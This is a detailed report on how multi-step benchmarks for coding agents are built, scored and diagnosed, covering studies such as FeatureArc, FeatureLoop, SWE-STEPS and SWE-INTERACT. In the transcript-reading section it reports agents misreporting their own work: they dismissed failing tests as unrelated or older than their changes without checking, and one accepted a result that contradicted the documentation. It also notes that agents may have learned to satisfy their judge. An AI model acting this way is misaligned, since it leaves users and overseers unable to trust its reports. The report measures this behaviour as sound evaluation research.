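For a simple average, a formula can replace the resampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives one that adds the correlations within each group of questions to the ordinary standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when treating all the questions as independent. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, which for Multi-step SWE are 69 and 574. Resampling is more convenient for scores such as the unbroken run or the pass rate after a failure.

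To compare two agents, the author should draw the same tasks for both and calculate the difference between their scores in each draw. Some tasks are usually easy for both agents and others hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference. The agents' separate intervals can therefore overlap even when the data show a clear difference.

Resampling understates the uncertainty when an agent never succeeds. Grok 4.7 didn't complete any of the 18 optimisation tasks, so every resample would also give zero. But the true share of such tasks it could solve within four runs might still be as high as 19%.

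With a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to attempt more tasks than to repeat the same ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs in which results vary five times as much between tasks as between runs of one task. There, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. The calculation leaves out the cost of creating the tasks, which may exceed the cost of the runs if the sequence is handwritten.

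An author with only one project, such as the notes program, can't resample tasks. Repeated runs can show how consistently each agent handles that project, but they provide no error bar for how well the agents would do on another.

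## What a failed step says about its cause

Evaluators who favour staged results often argue that a failed step is easier to explain than a failed project. An explanation can cover where the run first went wrong, what kind of work went wrong, or why the agent got it wrong. Test-guarded steps are good at showing where the run first went wrong. They show what kind of work went wrong only if their author designed them to separate different kinds of work. Finding out why the agent got it wrong takes further evidence.

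### How FeatureArc follows a feature

*FeatureArc* shows in detail how failures spread along a sequence. Each task follows one feature of an open-source project as it grows. In one task, the agent first adds a function that starts a run of an app, then one that also waits for the run to finish, then support for file inputs.

To build the tasks, Tencent's software draws a graph of related commits and searches it for chains of changes to one feature. A language model checks that every step (the paper calls them stages) extends that feature in a testable way. The software then removes these changes from the finished project and puts them back one step at a time, which gives reference code from before and after each step. Running the developers' tests on both versions identifies the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. A language model writes each step's requirements from the code change and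 its fail-to-pass tests.

The researchers sampled 100 of these tasks, dropped seven after trial runs exposed defects, and checked the others by hand. The final set has 73 tasks with 263 steps, from 53 projects in four programming languages.

Ten agents attempted every task. Each agent kept the same conversation and workspace throughout and never learned whether it had passed a step, so any fault stayed in the code unless the agent found it. After the last step, a separate set of tests checked the whole feature.

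### Where the runs went wrong

The agents passed 62.7% of first steps but completed only 28.5% of the features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

Most runs that failed did so in the first two steps. Of the 730 runs, 36.2% first failed at step one, 20.7% at step two and 13.2% later. These figures leave out 14 runs that failed a step but still ended with a working feature. Among agents that had passed every step so far, between 66.6% and 77.7% passed the next one, with no downward trend. Later steps were therefore not noticeably harder for these agents, although those that got that far were probably the stronger ones.

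In *FeatureArc*, agents passed the next step's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a step and 22.6% after failing one. Zeng and colleagues also report 70.2% for Multi-step SWE, but the match is a coincidence, since their figure counts only steps that received full credit.

The trajectory labels in *FeatureArc* suggest that faults from earlier steps contributed to the drop. These faults played a part in 72.9% of the failures after step one. They fully explained 47.1% of those failures and partly explained another 25.9%.

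In 94.9% of the steps that followed a failed step, the agent did not notice the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 steps and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair. The agents' own tests were little help. After a failed step, agents ended 713 steps with a passing test of their own, but only 24.5% of those steps passed the hidden tests of new behaviour.

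### How far to trust the labels

The pass rates come from running tests, but the figures for inherited faults and unnoticed errors depend on judgement. Three language models labelled every run using the same written definitions. Without seeing the hidden tests, they first described what the agent had done, including whether it noticed an earlier failure. They then read the test results and reference code to label the causes. The majority label counted, and the paper's first author decided cases where all three models disagreed.

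The same author also labelled 180 steps without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of labels matched in all 90 comparisons about inherited faults and in 56 of 60 about whether the agent had noticed an earlier error.

The second result is weaker than it looks because 94.9% of the labels are "never noticed", so someone who gave that answer every time would match about 57 of the 60. The three models' agreement with one another scored 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But they could all make the same mistake, and one of them, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents being evaluated.

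The match on inherited faults is stronger evidence that the models applied the definition consistently, but it does not prove that the faults caused the failures, because the researchers did not rerun the failed steps from reference code.

*FeatureArc* also can't show which kinds of work agents find hard, because every step extends a feature. If inherited faults are as common in evaluations that mix kinds of work as they are in *FeatureArc*, sorting failures by the kind of step where they appear will often attribute them to the wrong kind of work.

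### Diagnosing a failure at step 4

Suppose an agent passes steps 1 to 3 of the notes program. At step 4, the tag search works with the text file but fails with the database. The cause is in step 3, where the agent wrote a database back end that deletes the previous note whenever it saves a new one. The test for step 3 saved only one note, so it missed the fault. The score sheet therefore shows step 3, an architecture step, as passed and step 4, a functionality step, as failed.

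An evaluator can trace the fault with five checks:

1. Rerun the earlier tests on the workspaces saved after each step. Here they all pass, because the test from step 1 adds two notes but uses the text file by default. The evaluator should therefore also run it with `NOTES_BACKEND` set to `database`. It then fails on the workspace from step 3, so the fault was there before step 4 began.
2. Rerun step 4 several times from the reference code and as often from the agent's own. If the agent fails mainly from its own code, the evaluator can repair only the suspected fault there and try again. If the agent now passes, that fault was the obstacle, and the rest of its design was good enough.
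3. Inspect the first failing assertion. The test expected `["buy milk"]` and got an empty list. Listing all the notes with the database selected shows only "send report", so the program lost the note itself, not just its tag.
4. Read the transcript. It may show that the agent tried the database with only one note at step 3, or that it saw a note disappear at step 4 and carried on.
5. Repeat the whole run from step 1. If the agent writes the same fault in one run out of five, it may be an accident. Four out of five would suggest a recurring weakness.

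The diagnosis is that step 4 failed because of a fault in the database code from step 3. The fault does not show that the agent is bad at architecture, because step 3 mixes architecture with functionality. The author should also add a second note to the test for step 3 so that the fault shows up one step earlier in future runs.

#### What the rerun from reference code adds

Cuadron and Gupta show why the rerun should use the same request. They took requests that an agent had attempted after unknowingly failing the one before, and had the same model attempt them again from the developers' code. The table gives the share of attempts that failed the request's own tests:

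| Model | After a passed request (%) | After an unnoticed failure (%) | Same requests as in the previous column, from the developers' code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 |

Fable 5's failure rate is 18 percentage points higher when the code contains an earlier fault (first two columns). About half of that difference remains when the fault is gone, apparently because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. The other half, 8.7 points, may come from the fault itself, but its uncertainty interval includes zero. For Kimi K3, the state of the code explains the whole difference.

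The developers' code might also be easier to extend for reasons unrelated to the fault, but this probably explains little. When both versions had passed all their tests, agents did at most about four points worse on their own code than on the developers'. The rerun comparison used only two attempts per request, though, and two of the models ran with different settings from before.

#### What the failing assertion and the transcript add

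The failing assertion can also show whether the test was fair. For *FeatureArc*, the first author examined 60 failures in which the agent's own tests had passed and seemed to cover every requirement. The instructions stated the expected result in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the project's existing code implied it in the other 14. The agents had mostly misread the requirements or missed a case.

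In 18.1% of the steps that failed their tests of new behaviour, the tests did not compile, often because the agent's code used different types or lacked a function that the tests called. These failures have no failing assertion, so the evaluator has to start from the build error.

Transcripts also contain the agent's own explanations, which need checking. In 321 of the 367 cases in *FeatureArc* where a step ended with one of the agent's own tests failing, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or older than its changes. It had run the same test on the step's starting code in only 23 of them. In a run described by Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required 0, but accepted the result because the result matched the previous release's code.

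In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) look for the earliest decisive error, which is the first action the agent could have replaced with a better one to turn failure into success. Taken literally, this could often be the agent's first action, since a good enough replacement might solve the whole task. Their annotators therefore marked an action only if the agent had settled on a wrong direction and was no longer exploring.

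Two annotators agreed well on the location of the error, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance. When the annotators corrected the marked action in a sample of 30 failures and let the agent continue, it succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the marked errors contributed to the failures, though, as Wang and colleagues point out, it does not show that each was the only cause.

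### The limits of reading causes from failed steps

#### Several failures from one fault, and several faults in one failure

The number of failed tests is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) studied teams of agents building software such as a messaging program. In one run, a single broken prerequisite prevented 14 later checks from running. Failures of this kind appeared in 39% of runs.

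A step can also fail for several independent reasons. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, 20.9% of successful repairs to one requirement still left another unmet. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only failures with exactly one failing test, which cut their set from 364 to 102, so their results cover only the failures that are easiest to diagnose. A single run can also contain several plausible failure points. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports automated diagnoses that picked a later mistake than the one annotators had marked in the same chain of events.

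#### Labels that are too broad or inconsistent

A label such as "missed requirement" covers most failures but doesn't explain them. In EvoCode-Bench, it accounts for 87–90% of failures at every level of ability. More specific labels are harder to assign. When Cuadron and Gupta had two models choose among 17 labels for the same 275 failures, the models agreed on only 55%.

People find causes harder to label than symptoms. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. Two human annotators gave the same label for what had visibly gone wrong in 79% of cases, but for the cause in only 65%. The model that labelled the full set matched the agreed human labels 84% of the time for symptoms and 72% for causes.

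Definitions can also make two studies seem to disagree. In *FeatureArc*, later edits broke a feature in only 7.3% of the runs in which every step had passed its tests of new behaviour. In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, regression is the most common label for the first failure, at 44%. But that 44% is a share of first failures, not of successful runs, and their labels split failures of new behaviour among several categories. In their test results, the first failure involved new behaviour alone in 49–62% of the sequences that had a failure, depending on the model. Their sequences are also longer, and each request starts a new conversation, so the agent may not remember what it built.

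#### Weak agents that never reach the later steps

If runs stop at the first failure, they give little evidence of how the weakest agents would handle later steps. In EvoCode-Bench, 57.4% of the weaker models' failures came in the first fifth of a task, compared with 14.4% for the strongest. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that weak agents show few regressions partly because they stop before they have much working code to break. Evaluators should therefore compare failure profiles only on steps that all the agents attempted, preferably from the same starting code.

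#### Random variation between runs

If an agent has an independent 80% chance of passing each of six steps, it will fail at least one of them in 74% of runs. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks a specific skill.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running three models in two harnesses ten times on each SWE-bench Verified task. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. The paper's estimates imply that, given five attempts at each task, this agent would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time and another 37.4% only some of the time. When the agent fails once on a task in the second group, the failure shows very little about what it can do.

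Runs can still differ when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is set to zero. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two equivalent runs at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run but not in the other. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text. Small early differences can lead to quite different solutions.

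The rerun from reference code needs to be repeated for the same reason. Suppose the agent passes step 4 in four of five attempts from the reference code and in two of five from its own code. If the starting code made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. A split of five passes to one would occur about 5% of the time.

#### Failures that are not the agent's

A step can appear to fail because the test or environment is broken. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after repairs to Terminal-Bench, the average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%.

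Comparing agents can help find such steps. Cuadron and Gupta found that when two models both failed in the same sequence, their first failures were on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with an expected 5.4% if the positions were unrelated. Some of these requests may simply be hard.

Reading the evidence without running the code can also mislead. The first model judge in their study flagged a possible fault in the tests or instructions in about a third of 4,787 failures. A second model reran the 1,733 failures that were flagged or had no label. It confirmed a problem with the tests in 795 cases and attributed 743 to the agent. In nearly all 1,733 cases, another model or attempt had passed the same request from working code, so it was usually possible to pass even the tests with confirmed problems.

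## How dividing the work changes the score

A staged evaluation probably affects the ability it measures, because an agent that gets one request at a time has less to attend to and returns to the code more often. Developers divide long jobs for similar reasons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a harness that gives planning, writing and evaluation to separate agents so that the work stays coherent over several hours.

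Steps can also hinder an agent. An agent that knows the notes program needs two back ends can build a storage interface from the start. If it learns this only at step 3, it has to rework its own code, and by then its conversation may be full of old instructions. To find out whether steps help or hinder, researchers have to give agents the same project both all at once and in steps, then grade the results with the same tests.

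### The same project under three conditions

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* makes this comparison with FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 open-source projects. Each task has two to eight steps. In one task, for the drawing program Excalidraw, the agent first adds a menu to a selected shape, then makes the menu create a second shape joined to the first by an arrow. Later steps include adding blur effects and keeping the arrow attached when the user drags a shape.

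Twelve models attempted every task in the harness Claude Code under three conditions:

- Everything at once: the agent gets the complete specification and has one session to build it.
- In sequence: the agent gets one request at a time and responds once to each, keeping its code and conversation.
- In sequence with corrections: if a step fails, the agent also gets up to two reports of what is wrong, with a chance to fix the code after each.

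The starting code, final requirements and final tests are the same in all three. The agent passes a step only if the project's original behaviour still works and the program meets every requirement introduced so far. The agent succeeds at a task if its final program meets this rule for the last step.

| Model | Everything at once (%) | In sequence (%) | In sequence with corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
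| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 65.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| All 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |

Working in sequence raised success by 11.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval of 6.1 to 18.6. Corrections added another 12.4 points, with an interval of 8.3 to 17.1. Every model improved at both stages of the comparison.

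Dividing the work can also change which model scores higher. GLM 5.3 solved four more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Flash when given everything at once, but four fewer when working in sequence. Differences this small may be due to chance, but working in sequence raised GLM's score by 6.6 points and DeepSeek's by 19.7.

### A score that discounts for guidance

Four models tied at 43 completed tasks in the condition with corrections, though they needed different amounts of help. FeatureLoop's feedback-discounted score separates them by giving each step a weight:

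| When the step first passes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Before its request arrives, or on the first response at step 1 | 1 |
| On the first response to a later request | 0.5 |
| After one correction | 0.2 |
| After two corrections | 0.08 |
| Not within the allowed responses | 0 |

The task's score is the geometric mean of the weights, or zero if the final program fails. An agent that passes each of three steps on its first response scores (1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. If step 2 needs one correction, the score falls to (1 × 0.2 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.46. If the agent does not pass step 2 within its allowed responses but repairs it later, the score is zero even though the final program works.

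On this measure, the four tied models score between 40.8% and 45.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scores highest at 46.5%. That score is better than it looks, because the weights lower an agent's score for not anticipating later requests, and 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements depend on information the agent doesn't have beforehand. An agent that got every request right the first time but anticipated none would average about 65% across the 61 tasks.

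Only 113 (15.4%) of the 733 steps that failed after the first response passed within two corrections, 95 of them after one correction. This rate understates how often agents repair a new fault, because the cumulative rule counts an unrepaired fault again at every later step. Nearly half of the failures, 354, came from nine TypeScript tasks, six of which have five or six steps. Agents recovered from only 14 of those 354 failures, compared with 99 (26%) of the other 379.

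### Where the gains come from

The published counts suggest that the corrections, or the extra responses that came with them, produced the second gain. In the condition that allowed corrections, 369 of the 732 runs needed none, and all 369 succeeded. That is close to the 378 successes in the sequence condition without corrections, as expected, because the two conditions are identical until the first correction. The other 100 successes came from runs with at least one correction.

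Comparing individual runs would be misleading. In 119 cases, a model failed a task in the plain sequence but solved it when corrections were available. In 57 of these, the successful run never received a correction, so the difference was random variation between runs.

The corrections also give the agent information from the grader. A language model turns the failed checks into a report of up to two observable problems, and the requirements those checks test also count towards final success. Each correction also gives the agent another full response. No condition gave agents an extra response with a neutral message such as "check your work", so the results can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of another try.

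The first gain, from working in sequence, has several possible explanations besides the steps themselves. One is extra computation, since the average run used 6.9 million tokens with everything at once, 12.1 million in sequence and 17.8 million with corrections. But the models that used many more tokens didn't gain the most. GPT-6 Astra used 5.3 times as many tokens in sequence as with everything at once, and Grok 4.6 used only 19% more, yet both gained 9.8 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, with 24% more tokens.

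A likelier explanation seems to be that dividing the work gives the agent more chances to respond. An agent given all the requests at once has only one session, so if it stops too early, it can't continue. An agent given them one at a time returns to the code with each new request and may then notice and fix an earlier mistake.

The evaluator also adapts its requests to the agent's progress. Before sending each one, it runs the hidden tests and leaves out anything that already works, so the agent learns what is still missing. This probably matters little, because only 3.5% of steps passed their tests before the agent was asked to do them. The score may also change because the complete specification and the sequence of user messages are worded differently.

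### One issue split into three messages

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) found no comparable gain from splitting existing tasks. They work at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and based their approach on records of how developers use its agents. For a pilot, they took 700 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had a language model rewrite each issue as three messages. Together, the messages had to preserve every requirement and add none, and each had to ask for something the agent could act on immediately.

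Four models attempted the original and split versions of the issue three times each in mini-swe-agent, a small harness. The agents received no corrections, and the final tests stayed the same. Splitting the issue roughly doubled the cost, but the changes in success differed between models and were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

Slinko and colleagues ran no significance tests and call their comparisons directional. The flawed tasks that OpenAI later found in SWE-Bench Pro could also hide part of an effect, because an agent will fail a task under both conditions if no correct solution can pass it. Still, with 700 tasks, an average gain as large as FeatureLoop's would probably have shown up.

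The pilot includes a control that FeatureLoop lacks. For three of the models, Slinko and colleagues also sent the three rewritten messages together as one. Any difference between this version and the original issue comes from the rewriting, and any difference between it and the split version comes from sending the messages one at a time. With only one run per model, this control can't detect a small effect.

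Agents may solve different tasks even when their average score is unchanged. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) gave agents the same final requirements through different histories. One history stated the requirements directly, while others repeated them, split them up, replaced an old rule or cancelled a temporary one. The agents read the whole history before writing any code, so they had no earlier code to build on. The average success rate was 78.8% with the direct version and 78.7% with the other four. But in 35 of the 100 sets of runs where the direct version succeeded, at least one of the others failed.

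Much of that may be chance. If an agent that can solve a task fails 10% of its attempts at random, it will fail at least one of four further attempts 34% of the time. The experiment also covers only five tasks. Its design still helps separate the effect of how requirements arrive from the effect of code written along the way.

### Test feedback with and without steps

Separating the effect of steps from the effect of feedback requires giving feedback in both versions of the work. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 20 web applications. Their system, TDDev, opens each application in a browser, has a language model carry out the tests as a user would, and reports failures to the coding agent.

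All agents saw the requirements and acceptance tests from the start, but they worked in four ways:

- In the baseline, the agent built the application without TDDev's tools.
- In incremental work, it built one feature at a time. After each attempt, TDDev ran that feature's test and the earlier tests that had passed. The agent had up to five attempts per feature.
- In whole-project work, it built everything first, then had up to five rounds of testing and repair.
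- In agent-directed work, it had the testing tools and decided when to use them.

The scores below are the percentage of final tests passed, with half credit for a partial pass. The agents ran in a minimal harness, except where the table names OpenCode, which is an open-source harness.

| Model | Baseline | Incremental | Whole-project | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
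| MiniMax-M3 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 in OpenCode | 72.0 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5 with Sonnet as tester | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

The best protocol depended on the model. Sonnet did best when it managed its own testing. When Qwen3.5 tested its own work, only the incremental protocol improved its results. Qwen3.5 often clicked on the wrong thing and then reported a fault in the application, so the agent abandoned 48.8% of the features in incremental work. With Sonnet as the tester, the agent abandoned 12.1%, and all three protocols beat the baseline.

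Most of the improvement seems to come from feedback rather than from dividing the work. Whole-project work with feedback raised Sonnet's score by 15.4 points, and dividing the work into features added only 1.4 more. Incremental work scored 0.4 to 9.2 points higher than whole-project work in all five rows, but it also allowed more attempts and used 1.8 to 3.2 times as many additional tokens. With only 20 applications, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

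In whole-project repair, fixing one part of an application sometimes broke another. With MiniMax-M3 in the minimal harness, the in-loop test score fell between consecutive attempts for 14 of the 20 applications. Liang, Wan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the best intermediate version instead of the last one.

These gains may not fully carry over to hidden tests, because the tests that guided the work also graded the result. Sonnet also judged every final application, so agents that received Sonnet's feedback during the work may have learned to satisfy that judge.

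### One request at a time or one specification

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) compares sequential requests with a single specification on real pull requests. Its benchmark, SWE-STEPS, has 168 tasks made from 963 pull requests in six Python projects. The detailed comparison uses 15 tasks with 80 pull requests.

Agents either handled the requests one at a time, keeping their code and conversation from one request to the next, or received all of them in one document and began with an extra planning step. Both conditions allowed the same total number of work cycles, three for each pull request, and agents saw the test output after each cycle.

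| Model | Requests passed, one at a time (%) | Requests passed, one document (%) | Cost per task, one at a time | Cost per task, one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.75 | 45.00 | $21.46 | $47.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.75 | 38.75 | $17.47 | $27.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.75 | 37.50 | $12.33 | $17.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.25 | 27.50 | $5.41 | $10.70 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 32.50 | 37.50 | $4.75 | $7.56 |

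Three models did better with one request at a time, and two did better with the single document. On average, the five models scored 2.75 points higher with the sequence of requests. Results were also mixed in a larger comparison using another coding agent, Aider, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with the sequence and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini did slightly better with the document. Unlike in FeatureLoop and the JetBrains pilot, the single document cost more, perhaps because agents could keep working on it for as many cycles as the whole sequence allowed.

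The scores are not exactly equivalent, because the tests run soon after the agent works on each request in the sequence, but only at the end for the single-document version. A change that works at first and breaks later can therefore still count as a success in the sequence.

#### How old requests can interfere

Sequential work sometimes confused the agents. In one task from the data library pandas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a function that reads nested data. After seeing test results from a previous request about a different function, it reimplemented the earlier function instead. A language model put 20 of 45 failures (44.4%) in this category, called "solving previous issues". No human checks of these labels were reported, so the percentage is less certain than the example. A staged evaluation can therefore create a problem that an agent with a single specification would not face in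 the same form.

#### What happened to the code

Shastry and colleagues also used SonarQube to estimate the code's cognitive complexity (how hard it is to follow) and technical debt (how much work it would take to fix its problems) as the sequences progressed. Agents often added more of both than the human developers did. In the project Haystack, Gemini 3 Pro passed all seven requests, but its technical debt rose sharply in the last fifth of the sequence while the developers' stayed near zero.

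The results varied between projects. An agent that fails to make a change may leave the code simpler than the human version, so low complexity isn't always a good sign. The measurements show a difference between agents and people, but they cover only agents working one request at a time, so they can't show whether dividing the work made the agents' code worse.

### Why the results may differ

The studies' results are hard to reconcile because the studies differ in several ways at once. The most important difference may be how many chances the agent gets to respond when the work is undivided. In FeatureLoop, an agent with the complete specification gets one session and no corrections. In SWE-STEPS, it gets the same total number of cycles as the sequential agent and sees test output after each one. Working in sequence helps much less in SWE-STEPS, as one would expect if much of FeatureLoop's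 first gain came from extra chances to respond.

The content of the steps also matters. FeatureLoop's later requests often add substantial behaviour, and 32 of the 147 later groups introduce a capability distinct from the preceding request. Handling such requests one at a time may help an agent finish each one. The JetBrains pilot instead divides a single issue that the agent could already read in full. SWE-STEPS groups pull requests by date, and only 48.7% of its tasks contain requests that depend on each other.

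Finally, the effect can change with the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that harnesses build in assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these can become outdated as models improve. A sequence that helps one model stay on track may only add overhead for its successor. None of these studies varies the type of step, the feedback and the number of responses separately, so the explanations remain hypotheses.

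### A whole-project control on the same final tests

A staged score can be compared with the scores of other agents that received the same steps, feedback and budget, but not with a score from an ordinary single-task benchmark, even one built from the same repositories. To measure the effect of dividing the work, the evaluator needs a control in which the same agent attempts the whole project as one task and faces the same final tests.

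For the notes program, the control could work as follows:

1. Put all six instructions in one message, with the same wording and order as in the staged version.
2. Start from the same code and use the same model and harness.
3. After the first response, send five neutral messages asking the agent to check its work and continue. Both versions then allow six responses.
4. Give both versions the same kind and amount of test feedback, or give neither any.
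5. Run the final cumulative tests and structural checks on both finished programs, and record the tokens used.

If a later instruction reverses an earlier one, the combined message should state only the requirement that still applies. The evaluator should also try the combined message without the neutral messages, since a clearer specification can help by itself.

The control can't reproduce every kind of step. Step 2 asks the agent to move existing storage code, but an agent that sees all the instructions at once can put that code in the right folder from the beginning. Testing whether an agent can reorganise untidy code therefore still requires the staged run.

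The control also needs enough tasks or repeated runs. In FeatureLoop, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 tasks when given the work in sequence that it failed when given everything at once, and the reverse happened on five tasks. If the two conditions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Sixty-one tasks with one run each are too few to establish a ten-point gain for a single model, although the results for all 12 models together are much stronger evidence.

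## How closely test-guarded steps match real development

A staged evaluation can resemble real development in one respect and differ from it in another, so it helps to compare five properties separately:

| Property | What staged minimal tests reproduce | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the work | Requests that arrive one at a time and build on or reverse earlier ones | Users who choose the next request after seeing the last result |
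| Mix of requests | New features, reorganisation and interface design | Questions, planning and reviews, which change no code that a test could check |
| Authorship of the tests | Tests by someone else that the code must pass | The agent's own work of adding, changing and deleting tests |
| Completeness of the instructions | Detailed requests, like a well-written issue | Vague requests that the user clarifies later |
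| Earlier code | The agent's own code, if the workspace carries over | Code by several authors, and reviewers who catch faults before the next request |

### Requests in real coding sessions

The study by Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains covers the first two properties. It analyses 4,782 sessions, each a single conversation between a developer and the agent in a JetBrains editor. A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 user messages into 16 kinds of request.

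About half of the sessions (50.9%) had a single message, and 33% had three or more. First messages averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19. A benchmark with one request per task therefore matches the length of many real sessions, but it lacks their variety. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 44.8% of the developers' messages. In sessions of three or more messages, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% asked how the project's code worked. Users also switched between kinds of request, so a session might start with a new feature and then move to a question about existing behaviour, a plan and a review.

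These percentages are approximate. Three models that labelled the same 100 sessions agreed on only 76.1% of the labels on average, and nobody measured their accuracy against human labels.

With six requests and no questions, the notes program looks unlike most of these sessions. But a project can span many sessions, so the program's steps may be more like separate conversations than successive messages in one.

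Slinko and colleagues also classified sessions from three public collections and found a different pattern in each. In DataClaw, for example, users mostly asked the agent to run things, while SpecStory had more planning than the JetBrains sessions. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and recommend that evaluators name a group of users, measure how those users work, and match the evaluation to them.

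To measure the match, they compare the evaluation with the target sessions on the number of messages (*L*), the kinds of request (*T*) and the transitions from one kind to the next (*R*). Each similarity *S* runs from 0 for distributions with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. It equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The overall score is the geometric mean:

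score = 100 × (*S*ₗ × *S*ₜ × *S*ᵣ)^(1/3)

For SWE-Bench Pro tasks split into three messages, the similarities were 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, which gives a score of 59.6. Adding questions about the project's code to 255 of the 700 tasks raised the score to 77.8. The original tasks score zero, but only because the target leaves out all sessions with fewer than three messages. The score also doesn't measure how complete each message is, so an evaluation could get a perfect score with much clearer instructions than real users give.

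Benchmarks that share a label such as "new feature" can still differ in other ways. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference solutions for 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three measures: how widely each change spread through the project, how much code it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, even when both were labelled as testing the same kind of task.

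The second measure, which they call novelty, is easy to apply to a staged evaluation:

novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines removed)

In the notes program, the export command would score close to 1. Moving storage into its own module would score about 0.5, because most of the lines removed from one file reappear in another. An author could calculate this score for every reference solution and compare the results with the scores of a team's completed changes.

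### Vague requests and users who respond

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when the user does not begin with a full specification. It used 75 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE, with their original final tests, and had a language model play the user. The simulated user knew all the requirements but opened with a short, vague request, then inspected the agent's files and revealed the remaining requirements gradually, often as corrections. The researchers modelled it on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions. Users of this type write short, casual messages and insist on exact details.

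The table shows the share of tasks solved. In the second column, a neutral user gives the agent the requirements when asked. In the last two columns, different models play the demanding user.

| Agent's model | Full specification (%) | Neutral user (%) | Demanding user, played by Opus 4.7 (%) | Demanding user, played by GPT 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
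| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

The two strongest models solve about half of the tasks with a full specification but only about a quarter with the demanding user. Vagueness seems to explain little of this drop, since GPT 5.5 already falls to 29.3% with the neutral user. Unlike the original tasks, the interactive versions also require the agent to request information through a tool, save a plan and commit every revision, and the simulated user may leave out details when it restates the specification.

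The failures also suggest that working out the user's goal was not the main obstacle. The best models' first plans often covered more than 80% of the requirements, most of which the user had not yet mentioned. When a language model labelled 287 failed runs, technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Another 12% were for requirements the simulated user had never revealed, which is a fault in the evaluation.

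Minimal tests are hard to combine with vague requests, because a request such as "help me find old notes" allows many reasonable responses. An evaluator could not fairly fail an agent that added text search when the user had tags in mind. Raghavendra and colleagues avoid this problem by running the tests only at the end, once the user has revealed the requirements, but they have no test results for individual requests.

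### Tests and code by several authors

A staged evaluation doesn't grade the agent's own tests, but in real projects, tests are part of the work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of 114,134 accepted pull requests in 391 Java projects changed test code.

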